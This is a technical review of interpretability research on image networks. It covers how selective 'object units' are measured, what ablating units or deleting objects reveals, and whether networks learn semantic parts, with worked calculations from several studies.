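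Scoring a unit against whole-image labels also counts some correct responses as errors. A street scene labeled "traffic light" may contain a bus, and a bus unit's response to it would count as an error. ImageNet also has separate categories for streetcars, minivans and fire engines. If a unit that responds to large boxy vehicles were called a bus unit, its responses to those categories would count as errors, even though it is selective for a broader group of vehicles.

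Some hit rates are low because the label covers more than the unit detects. Zhou and colleagues had already reported six lamp units that each respond to a different type of lamp. If each one detected a different sixth of all lamps and nothing else, every unit would have a hit rate of 17% for "lamp", although the six together would find them all. A fair test would measure a chandelier unit against chandeliers, but neither ImageNet nor SUN has labels detailed enough for this.

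These points weaken the conclusion that convolutional networks have no object detectors. But the top 60 images are still poor evidence that a unit detects its object reliably, since they are only 0.03% of a collection of 200,000 photographs. The monarch unit has nearly perfect precision among its top-ranked images, but it is also active, less strongly, for tens of thousands of other photographs.

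### Measures that disagree

Researchers have used several other measures of selectivity, and a unit can do well on one and badly on another. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class, μ_A, with its average for everything else, μ_B:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

Gale and colleagues found 1,487 fc7 units with selectivity scores above 0.9. One fc6 unit scored 0.93 for a class, although only one of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to that class. This can happen because many units are inactive for most photographs, which keeps μ_B, the mean response to images outside the class, close to zero. A moderate response to the class is then enough for a high score, even if other images activate the unit far more strongly. One fc7 unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", although the most common class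 among its top images was "orangutan".

Volunteers also looked at 100 images per unit that a program had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and said whether the images showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of the volunteers saw one in only 4.3% of conv5 units, compared with 59.3% of output units, each of which stands for one ImageNet category. The conv5 figure probably understates how many units have a recognisable theme, because the method fails for many output units, whose meaning is known, and because volunteers had to answer no when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

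The disagreement persists in newer work. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four measures of face selectivity on a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they treated each position on a feature map as a separate unit, a simple index classified up to 20% of units as face-selective, based on whether the response to faces was about twice the response to other things. The other three measures classified at most 3%. When Lado and Dobs combined the positions and judged whole filters, the highest share came from one of those three, d-prime (the difference between the average responses divided by the spread of the responses), which classified up to 35% of filters as face-selective.

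They then used each measure to choose the same number of filters and trained classifiers on the activations of each set to tell 100 people apart. Accuracy was much the same for every set. The choice of measure therefore strongly affects how many face units a researcher reports, but in this network it had little effect on how much identity information the chosen units carried.

### Testing the measures themselves

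In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) looked for a principled way to choose among measures of how well a description fits a unit. They start from two lists of numbers, one giving the unit's activation for each image and the other giving the presence of the described thing in each image, according to labels, people or a model. Nearly every published way of judging a description is a formula that compares these two lists. The framework covers 19 methods and 18 formulas.

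Their vocabulary conflicts with that of the earlier papers. Zhou and colleagues, like Gale and colleagues, treat the object as the truth and the unit as a classifier that tries to detect it. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the description as an attempt to predict it. This swaps the names of two quantities:

| Quantity | Object as the truth (2014, 2020) | Unit's activity as the truth (2025) |
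|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that contain the object | precision | recall |
| Share of images with the object that activate the unit | recall, or hit rate | precision |

When the 2025 paper warns against relying on recall alone, it is criticising the measure that Zhou and colleagues called precision.

A good measure should give a correct description a higher score than one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues check this with two tests. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A measure passes if the score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests. This must hold for real units and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

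A measure of how reliably a unit detects its object can fail, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a collection of a million photographs includes 4,000 of aircraft of all kinds. Of these, 2,000 show airplanes, including 1,000 that show airliners. The unit is active for exactly the 2,000 airplane photographs.

| Description | Precision (2014 sense) | Balanced accuracy | IoU, counting whole images |
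|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Airliner (too narrow) | 50% | 99.95% | 50% |
| Aircraft (too broad) | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The 2014 measure gives "airplane" and "aircraft" the same score, because every active photograph fits both words. In the extra labels test, its score did not fall for any unit. Balanced accuracy, which Bau and colleagues used for the airplane unit, has the opposite weakness, in that it barely penalizes a description that is too narrow. Under the description "airliner", the 1,000 photographs of other airplanes count as false alarms, but they hardly lower the score because they are so few among the 999,000 photographs without an airliner. In the missing labels test with real units, balanced accuracy fell in only 64% of cases. Gale and colleagues recommend informedness over precision, but informedness is balanced accuracy on another scale,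 so it fails in the same way.

Most of the failures happen because the concept is rare. When a concept appears in more than a tenth of the images, the extra labels change the score on nearly all the measures, but the change shrinks towards zero as the concept becomes rarer. Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and a form of average precision.

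Passing such tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units whose function they knew, such as output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and the airplane unit's form of balanced accuracy both averaged 0.81, and precision in the 2014 sense averaged 0.67. The tie at 0.81 suggests that failing the missing labels test need not matter much when the candidate descriptions are quite different. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that units in the middle of a network may behave differently from output units.

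IoU passes both sanity checks, but they don't determine how high a score must be, and the 4% threshold in *Network Dissection* is low. If a unit's active region and the object are equally large and their IoU is 4%, less than 8% of the active region lies on the object. The result also depends on which photographs are used. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that units in the language model BERT seemed to have one clear meaning on one collection of texts and a different meaning on another. The GoogLeNet unit that matched buses in one set of photographs but had no buses among its top 100 ImageNet photographs may be a similar case.

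Treating each unit as either on or off lets us calculate correlation from the counts above. The monarch example, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, has a correlation of only 0.12 with the presence of a monarch. The best bus unit in the scene-trained VGG-16, counted as on for its top 100 images, has a correlation of 0.30, even though its informedness at that threshold is 0.18. Using the full range of activations would change both correlations. For comparison, the best automatic naming method in the crowd-worker study averaged a correlation of about 0.2.

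## What happens when an object or a unit is removed

A unit can respond reliably to beds and still have little or no effect on the network's answer, because later layers may give its output little weight. A network can also depend on beds even if no single unit detects them. Researchers have tested whether a network depends on an object by removing the object from the photograph, and whether it depends on a unit by removing the unit from the network, recording how the answers change in each case.

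### Deleting objects from the photograph

Zhou and colleagues took photographs that Places-CNN classified correctly and reduced each one to a minimal image, which contains as little as possible while the network still gives the right label. Neuroscientists had simplified pictures in a similar way to study cells in the monkey visual system. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into segments.
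2. Try deleting each segment alone, and record the network's score for the correct scene.
3. Delete for good the segment whose loss lowers that score least.
4. Repeat with the remaining segments until the network names a different scene. The last picture it classified correctly is the minimal image.

The researchers deleted segments by editing the image's gradients, which are the differences between neighbouring pixels. This technique from computer graphics presumably blends the gap into its surroundings instead of leaving a hard-edged hole.

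In the first version, a program found the segments by looking for edges and uniform regions. The minimal images of bedrooms usually kept the region of the bed, and those of art galleries kept the paintings. These segments have no names, so a person has to look at what is left and say what it is. The second version used SUN photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Each deletion then removed a named object, and the researchers could count what survived:

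| Scene | Objects left in the minimal images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The bedroom figures fit the idea that the network uses discriminative objects and not just common ones. Nearly every bedroom has walls, yet walls remained in only 28% of the minimal images. Size alone can't explain this, since a wall often fills more of the picture than a bed does. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often an object would remain if segments were deleted at random, so it is unclear how far above chance the lower percentages are.

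An object that survives the deletion procedure was enough, with whatever else remained, for the network to give the right answer, but the network may not have needed it. Suppose the bed in a photograph contributes 5 points of evidence for "bedroom", a lamp 3, curtains 2 and the wall 1, and the network answers "bedroom" when the total is above 4. The procedure deletes the wall, the curtains and the lamp, and the bed remains. But deleting only the bed would have left 6 points, and the answer would still have been "bedroom". To show that the network needs beds, one would have to delete only the bed from the original photograph.

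The procedure also uses only the network's final score, and deleting a bed removes its shape, fabric, folds and colour together. The minimal images would look the same whether Places-CNN used one bed unit or a hundred units that each respond a little to soft surfaces.

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model proposes names for a unit and an image generator makes pictures to test them. To check the names, they used a generative model to remove the named object from photographs in Places365, the version of Places with 365 scene classes, and measured how the unit's activation changed. Removing a volcano reduced one unit's activation almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. Removing or altering a barometer reduced a third unit's activation.

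These are selected examples, and the generator sometimes failed to remove the object or added artefacts. If a unit's activation stays high after the edit, the unit may be misnamed or the edit may have failed. Even when the edit works and the activation falls, this shows only that the object activates the unit. To test whether the unit affects the network's answer, researchers use ablation, setting the unit's output to zero for every photograph without retraining the network.

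### The claim that selective units matter little

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network (ResNet-50) for ImageNet. They compared the damage from each ablation with the unit's class selectivity, the index that compares a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all the others.

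Removing more selective units did little or no extra harm. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 for the digits. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm than removing others. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods for understanding networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

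Their other experiments made selective units look even less desirable by suggesting that poor networks depend more on single units. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new photographs were also more robust to ablation than the five that did worst.

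This evidence doesn't transfer directly to bed units, because the index measures selectivity for the classes the network has to name. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure selectivity for features, and a bed is a feature of several scenes. In a network with 365 scene classes, an ideal object detector might have an average activation of 10 in every class that contains its object and 0 in the rest. If beds appear in 5 classes, the 364 classes other than the top one average 40/364 = 0.11, and the index is 0.98. If people appear in 200 classes, the other classes average 1,990/364 = 5.47, and the index is only 0.29. Both units detect their object perfectly, but the person unit has a lower index because people appear in more scenes.

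### What an average over 365 classes hides

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which shares two authors with the 2014 study, replied to Morcos and colleagues in the same year. It ablated units in AlexNet and in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and measured the drop in accuracy for each class as well as overall. One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

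These numbers are compatible because every class has the same number of test photographs, so the overall drop is the plain average of the class drops:

overall drop = (1/365) · Σ (drop in class c), summed over the 365 classes

An average drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes is a total of 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them, which leaves 35 points across the other 363 classes, or less than 0.1 point each on average.

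According to the paper, the test set has 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in all. A drop of 0.2 percentage points is therefore a net loss of 146 correctly classified photographs, including 46 of youth hostels and 30 of bedrooms. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the true net loss could be anywhere from about 73 to 219 photographs. At the low end, the other classes combined would have gained slightly.

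Other units showed the same pattern. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to signs on a white background lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. For more than half of the conv5 units in the scene network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but removing any single unit in the three convolutional layers shown lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

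The paper also confirms the finding it was meant to explain. Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. In an invented example, removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of two classes, so the average over all 365 classes falls by 40/365 = 0.11 points. Removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by half a point on each of 300 classes, so the average falls by 150/365 = 0.41 points, even though the effect on any one class is too small to notice.

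A unit's class selectivity predicted the damage to its worst-hit class better than its match with a visual concept did. The paper's interpretation is that concept units contribute to many classes, as a lamp or person unit would be expected to. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights was related to both kinds of damage. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) also examines the link between weights and damage, but ranks neurons by how much removing them changes the network's accuracy. This ranking can miss a unit that matters a great deal to only two classes.

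### Whether the worst class is just bad luck

Picking the worst result among 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class would look badly affected even if the ablation changed answers at random. The size of the exaggeration depends on how many answers change.

Suppose that removing a unit turns, on average, 5% of the photographs in every class from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, so the average loss is zero. With 200 photographs per class, the net number lost in one class has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.10) = 4.5 photographs, or 2.2 percentage points. The largest loss among 365 classes is typically about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, so the worst class would seem to lose about 6.5 points even though the unit had no special importance for it.

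The number of photographs is also uncertain. Bau and colleagues give 100 validation photographs per class for the same scene dataset, not 200. With 100, the loss expected by chance in the worst class rises to about 9 points.

The drops of 15, 23 and 50 points are well above these noise estimates. The claim about more than half of the conv5 units is less certain, because it counts every unit whose worst class lost over 10 points, and some of those drops may be only slightly above the noise. The 5% is a guess, and a unit that changed more answers would produce more noise.

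The paper contains better evidence than this rough calculation that the losses are not noise. Random changes would produce gains as large as the losses, but the classes that improved after an ablation improved only slightly. The improved classes also had no evident connection with the unit, whereas the most damaged classes matched it well. Suppose ten of the 365 classes feature flowing water. Three classes drawn at random would all come from those ten about once in 67,000 draws, so noise is a poor explanation for why removing a waterfall unit hurts recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. However, the published examples are presumably among the clearest.

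The researchers also compared units with random directions. They rotated the space of activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. Ablating a random direction did less damage to its worst-hit class than ablating a unit usually did. The worst of 365 classes was selected in both cases, so the selection alone can't explain the difference. The result also partly answers the challenge from Szegedy and colleagues, who had found single units no more meaningful than random mixtures.

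The paper also tests whether the class that each ablation hurts most can be predicted from the unit's overlap with labelled concepts. A simple classifier was fitted to the units of three AlexNets and tested on the units of two others, all five trained from different random weights. It picked the worst-hit class correctly 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. A few fragile classes may have been the worst-hit class for many different units, which would make the task easier, and the paper gives no score for always guessing the most common one. Still, the result would be hard to obtain if the worst-hit classes were mostly accidental.

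### Removing the units behind a ski resort

Bau and colleagues removed larger groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene network. They ranked all 512 units by how much removing each one worsened the network's recognition of one scene class. For ski resorts, the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

They measured performance as balanced accuracy in telling ski resorts from all other scenes, so guessing gives 50%. The third column of the table converts this to informedness:

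| Units left in the layer | Balanced accuracy, ski resorts | Informedness | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 0.63 | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | 0.28 | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 0.07 | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 0.55 | 2.1% |

Removing four units, less than 1% of the layer, reduces the network's informedness about ski resorts by 55%. Removing 20 reduces it by 89%. Keeping only those 20 units in the layer preserves 88% of it. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and measured the effects on different ones, so they did not choose units because removing them happened to hurt performance on the test set.

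The pattern holds for the other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class, balanced accuracy for that class averaged 53.0%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points on average. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* had found a similar result in AlexNet. Removing the five most important conv5 units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

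In the ski-resort test, the small fall in overall accuracy, from 53.3% to 52.6%, again hides some damage, because it adds up to about 256 percentage points over 365 classes. If false alarms are rare, ski resorts lose roughly 56 of those points and the other classes lose about 200 in total. This makes sense if the units detect snow and trees, which other scenes also contain. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes were easier to interpret than units important to one class or none.

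The result for the 20 remaining units needs more caution because very different error rates can produce the same balanced accuracy of about 77.7%. The network might recognise 56% of ski resorts and almost never mislabel anything else as one, or it might recognise 95% of ski resorts but also give that label to 40% of all other photographs. Overall accuracy fell to 2.1%, so the network mislabels nearly all photographs of other scenes. The 20 units carry enough information to separate ski resorts from other scenes fairly well, but they may not be enough for a usable ski-resort label in an ordinary collection.

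The ranking selects units for their effect on a class, not for detecting objects. The object names come from a separate matching step. Bau and colleagues also linked object units to classes by making tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort until the network called it a bedroom. The picture looked the same to a person, but the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of the bed, head and sofa units rose. Across 1,000 altered photographs, the units that changed most were important to the original class and to the false one. This is good evidence that the network's answers change with these units' activations, because the researchers did not edit the units directly.

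### Why zero may exaggerate the damage

Both sets of scene experiments ablate a unit by setting its output to zero. Zero is a common output for a conv5 unit, but using it for ablation is a problem because it also signals that an object is absent. Later layers have learned from photographs in which the bed unit is at zero because there is no bed.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing an activation, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the picture, and only this effect shows how much the network needed the unit. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the picture as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

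The difference between having no information about an object and having evidence that it is absent can change the network's answer. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a bed appears in 90% of bedrooms and 5% of other scenes, and that the rest of a photograph gives odds of 4 to 1 for "bedroom". Seeing the bed multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18, to 72 to 1. With no information about the bed, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and "bedroom" is still the best answer. But if a zero from the bed unit acts as evidence that there is no bed, it multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds fall to 0.42 to 1, and the answer changes. An experimenter would record that the network can't recognise the photograph without its bed unit, even though the remaining evidence was sufficient.

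Li and Janson propose replacing the activation with whatever constant does the least damage. No constant carries information about the particular picture, so any extra damage from using zero must come from spoofing. They tested this in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences where the model has to supply the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zero did. The components were the attention heads and MLP blocks that make up most of such a model, so the figure is weak evidence of how much extra damage zero does when it replaces the activation of a convolutional unit.

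Evidence from image networks is mixed. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a CIFAR-10 feature map with its average did more damage than replacing it with zero, perhaps because a mostly inactive unit seldom takes its average value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), another study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages as a check. Replacing the bed unit's activation with its average would show how much of the 23-point loss for youth hostels is spoofing.

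### Units that can stand in for each other

Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is. If two units both detect beds, the network may still classify the scene correctly after either one is removed, so each will seem dispensable. The network isn't retrained after the removal, so the remaining unit responds to beds just as it did before.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least selective. They used small fully connected networks, trained many times from different random weights on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Across a whole network, selectivity predicted importance poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Within each layer, however, more selective units were more important, at least in networks that replace negative values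 with zero.

Both findings can be true because selectivity and the damage caused by removal vary from layer to layer. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3 and cause damage of 8 and 10 when removed, while two late units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.9 and cause damage of 1 and 3. In each layer, the more selective unit matters more. When the layers are pooled, the more selective units seem to matter less because they come from the layer where removal does less damage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It doesn't fully explain the original result, since Morcos and colleagues also checked layers separately. But they removed units individually, so a unit could seem unimportant because other units carry the same information.

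Training affects how far units can substitute for each other. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes a scene network trained with dropout on conv5, which switches off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. With dropout, removing any single conv5 unit did less harm to the class it affected most, and fewer units matched a recognisable concept. Units in conv4 became more important, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower. A scene network can therefore perform nearly as well with its information spread more widely, and the importance of a single bed unit depends partly on how the network was trained.

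### Training networks with less selectivity

Ablation removes a unit from a network that has learned to work with it. It can't show whether a network needs to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what training rewards. They added a term to the usual error:

loss = classification error − α · (average class selectivity)

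Training tries to make the loss small. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α encourages it, and zero gives ordinary training.

With α = −1, average selectivity in a ResNet-18 fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could cut a smaller network's selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering its accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy was about 25%.

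The penalty could have moved class information from single units into mixtures of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not just moved into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, though, this maximum hardly changed, so class information close to the output may have survived in mixtures even when single units lost it.

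This is strong evidence that networks can classify photographs well without units devoted to single classes. It doesn't show that scene networks can do without object units, because Leavitt and Morcos used only object-classification tasks and their penalty applies to selectivity for the labels. The ideal person unit described above would have an index of only 0.29, so a scene network might satisfy the penalty by relying more on objects that many scenes share. A direct test would be to train a scene network with a penalty on units that match objects such as beds, lamps and trees, and measure its accuracy.

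It is also unclear why ordinary training produces selective units at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ten ResNet-50s through training on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the photographs, then fell in the early and middle layers. When they penalised selectivity in those layers from the start, the network learned less well, but when they did so only after the first pass, it did almost as well as usual. They suggest that many selective units in finished networks are left over from an early stage of training when they were useful.

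In the last part of the network, however, selectivity stayed high, and removing the most selective units did more harm than removing random ones, whereas in the early and middle layers it did less. The late-layer result is more relevant to scene networks because their object units are also most common in the last convolutional layers. But it doesn't extend to every late layer. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found that deleting a selective unit from a fully connected layer slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective units reduced it. Networks with both kinds of unit still performed best.

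### Ablation in newer networks

The images that activate a unit most strongly show what it responds to, but a highly active unit may have little effect on the network's answer or may even lower that answer's score. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore selected units by their contribution, which combines a unit's activation with the effect of that activation on the network's highest score. They trained a second network to find groups of units that tend to contribute together and matched each group with an ImageNet class.

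In a ResNet-50, removing 2% of a layer's units greatly reduced accuracy for "black widow", a spider, and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected units produced a network that could recognise that class and little else. This resembles the ski-resort result, but in a more modern network trained on objects. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers needed to remove fewer units to stop the network recognising a class when they chose the units by contribution rather than by activation. Crowd workers label a unit based only on its activation, so their label may be a poor guide to which classes depend on the unit.

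Melander and colleagues also applied the method to a vision transformer. Contribution was again the better guide, but ablation was less effective overall than in convolutional networks. They suspect that their way of combining positions, carried over from convolutional networks, may not suit a transformer.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar test for faces in Topo-Omni, a model whose units are arranged on a sheet, somewhat like the surface of the brain. Suppressing the 10% of units in its vision encoder that were most selective for faces impaired face recognition, while suppressing the regions for bodies, scenes or objects left it almost intact. Raising the activity of the face units also made the model more likely to report a face, and raising activity in the other regions had much weaker effects. The experiment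 supports a specialised region for faces, but it suppressed too many units at once to show that any single one is indispensable.

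## Whether networks learn the parts of what they classify

Zhou and colleagues explained their object units by noting that objects are the parts of scenes. This suggests that a network trained to classify things generally develops detectors for their parts. Training on scenes should then produce units for beds and lamps, and training on objects should produce units for wheels, heads and legs.

The 2014 results fit this rule only loosely. Crowd workers found more object-part units in ImageNet-CNN than in Places-CNN, though the closer framing of ImageNet photographs may explain some of the difference. But ImageNet-CNN also had 15 dog units, and dogs are not parts of any class it was trained to recognize. A better test would start with parts that people had already outlined and check how many of them the units detect.

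### Turning filters into part detectors

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) ran such a test for semantic parts, the pieces of an object that people have words for. They used PASCAL-Part, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined object parts. After merging near-duplicates, such as a car's left and right wheels, and dropping tiny or rare parts, they had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs to detect 20 kinds of object. The training labels marked whole objects but no parts.

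A conv5 filter is a poor part detector if left to itself. Its theoretical receptive field is a square 163 pixels wide, and a horse's leg is long and thin. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore helped the filters in several ways:

1. They cropped each photograph to a single object and counted every local peak in a filter's feature map as a detection, however weak.
2. They adjusted the box around each peak. A linear regression predicted the part's centre, width and height from the peak's position and the 3 × 3 block of activations around it. Each pairing of a filter with a part had its own regression.
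3. They counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.4, and scored the filter by average precision.
4. They searched for groups of filters that detected the part better together than any one filter did alone.

The search used a genetic algorithm because 256 filters can form too many groups to test them all. Each group was represented as a string of 256 digits, with a one for each filter in the group and a zero for each filter outside it. The algorithm started with 200 random strings, each selecting about five filters, and scored each string by the average precision of its filters' pooled detections. It then favoured the higher-scoring strings, recombined pairs of them, flipped some digits at random, and repeated this process for 100 generations.

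In conv5, the best single filter for each part had a mean average precision of 6.1% without the box adjustment and 19.0% with it. The groups of filters found by the genetic algorithm reached 24.2%. Combining the same number of individually best filters gave 18.8%, because those filters tended to detect the same versions of a part and their false alarms added up.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if its best group of filters reached an average precision of 30%. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged. Groups reached 72.3% for horse torsos and 59.1% for cat heads, but only 6.6% for horse ears and 2.6% for human feet. For human heads, a single filter reached 58.2%, and no group found in the search did better.

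The result looks much better if false alarms don't count. For 71 of the 105 parts, some group detected more than half of the examples. So the network often responds to a part but, much like the monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined, it also responds to other things.

Even 34 may be too high, because the researchers tested the network on photographs from its own training set and apparently fitted the box adjustments and chose the groups on them too. The adjustment also explains part of the result. With it, even the filters in the first layer, which respond to little more than edges and colours, reached 9.6%, and one of them detected the bodies of bottles with an average precision of 73%. A bottle's body fills most of the crop, so a box of roughly the right size in the middle will usually be correct.

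### Large parts and useful parts

If networks learn parts because parts help with the task, the most useful parts should have the best detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured usefulness by blacking out a part and recording how much the network's score for the object fell. The most useful parts were heads for cats, wheels for bicycles, doors and wheels for cars, and windows for buses, perhaps because a bus's wheels are often hidden in these photographs.

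Across parts, usefulness had a correlation of 0.65 with the average precision of the best group. The researchers take this as confirmation that networks learn the parts that help them tell objects apart. However, a part's size had a correlation of 0.87 with its usefulness and 0.7 with its average precision. The partial correlation between usefulness and precision, controlling for size, is then

(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.87) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.87²)] ≈ 0.12

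Because the paper gives the 0.7 to only one decimal place, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.23. Size therefore accounts for most of the relationship. Blacking out a large part removes more of the picture, and a coarse detector hits a large part more easily, so both measures would be higher for torsos than for ears even if the network were no more likely to learn useful parts. Wheels and human heads are exceptions that support the researchers' view. They take up only about a fifth of the object, yet their detectors reach about 60%.

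### The same test on a scene network

The rule also predicts that a network trained on scenes should have worse detectors for object parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran the test on several AlexNets, including one trained on the 205 scene categories of Places. The scores are mean average precision over the 105 parts, using the best groups of filters:

| Training | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
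| ImageNet, then object detection on PASCAL | 19.1% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| Object classification on ImageNet | 20.0% | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| Scene classification on Places | 17.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Object detection on PASCAL only | 14.5% | 16.2% | 18.2% |

The rule predicts this order. The scores of the two ImageNet-trained networks also rise from layer to layer, while the scene network's scores barely change, perhaps because its later layers serve some other purpose.

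The gap is modest, though. The scene network reached three quarters of the top score and matched the network trained only on PASCAL, which had learned to detect the same objects whose parts were being tested. The researchers attribute the PASCAL network's low score to its small training set. That can't explain the scene network's score, since Places is larger than ImageNet. Framing might again be part of the reason, because each test crop shows a single object close up. Running the test on objects at the size they have in scenes would show how much framing matters.

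### What people saw in each filter

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as door handles, so the test could miss filters that respond to those parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also had two expert annotators look at the filters. For each of the 256 conv5 filters and each of the 16 object classes, an annotator saw the ten pictures of that class that activated the filter most, with the active areas highlighted. If the same thing was highlighted in at least seven of the ten pictures, the annotator named it.

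For an average class, 7% of the filters responded to a semantic part, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part, or several parts together. Most of the rest had no theme the annotators could identify.

This 7% is an average over classes, so it does not mean that 93% of the filters never respond to a part. It amounts to about 290 pairings of a filter with a class, which could come from a few dozen filters that respond to parts of many classes or from nearly every filter in the layer. The annotators saw each filter's strongest images within one class, so a good detector of cat faces would look meaningless when the ten pictures showed buses. By contrast, the crowd workers who gave valid descriptions to three quarters of the conv5 units in Places-CNN saw each unit's strongest images from a whole collection.

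Filters that matter to a class are much more likely to match one of its parts. The researchers removed each filter in turn and recorded how far the score for the class fell. On average, nine filters per class stood out clearly, and 40% of those responded to a semantic part. Another 30% responded to something else, mostly pieces or assemblies of parts, and 18% to nothing recognisable. Removing these nine filters together lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6 points. Removing the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8.

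This is the study's best support for the idea that object networks rely on parts. But more than half of the important filters don't match anything in a list of named parts, which is evidence against a simple version of that idea. One bird filter, for example, responds to the wing and the tail together. Zhou and colleagues had already warned that the useful parts of a face might differ from the eyes, nose and mouth.

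One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. It may respond to several unrelated things. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also suggest that the three could share some property that people don't notice. One possibility is that they all touch the ground. Showing the filter an upturned car would help test this. If the activation disappeared, the filter would be responding not only to the part but also to its position in the picture.

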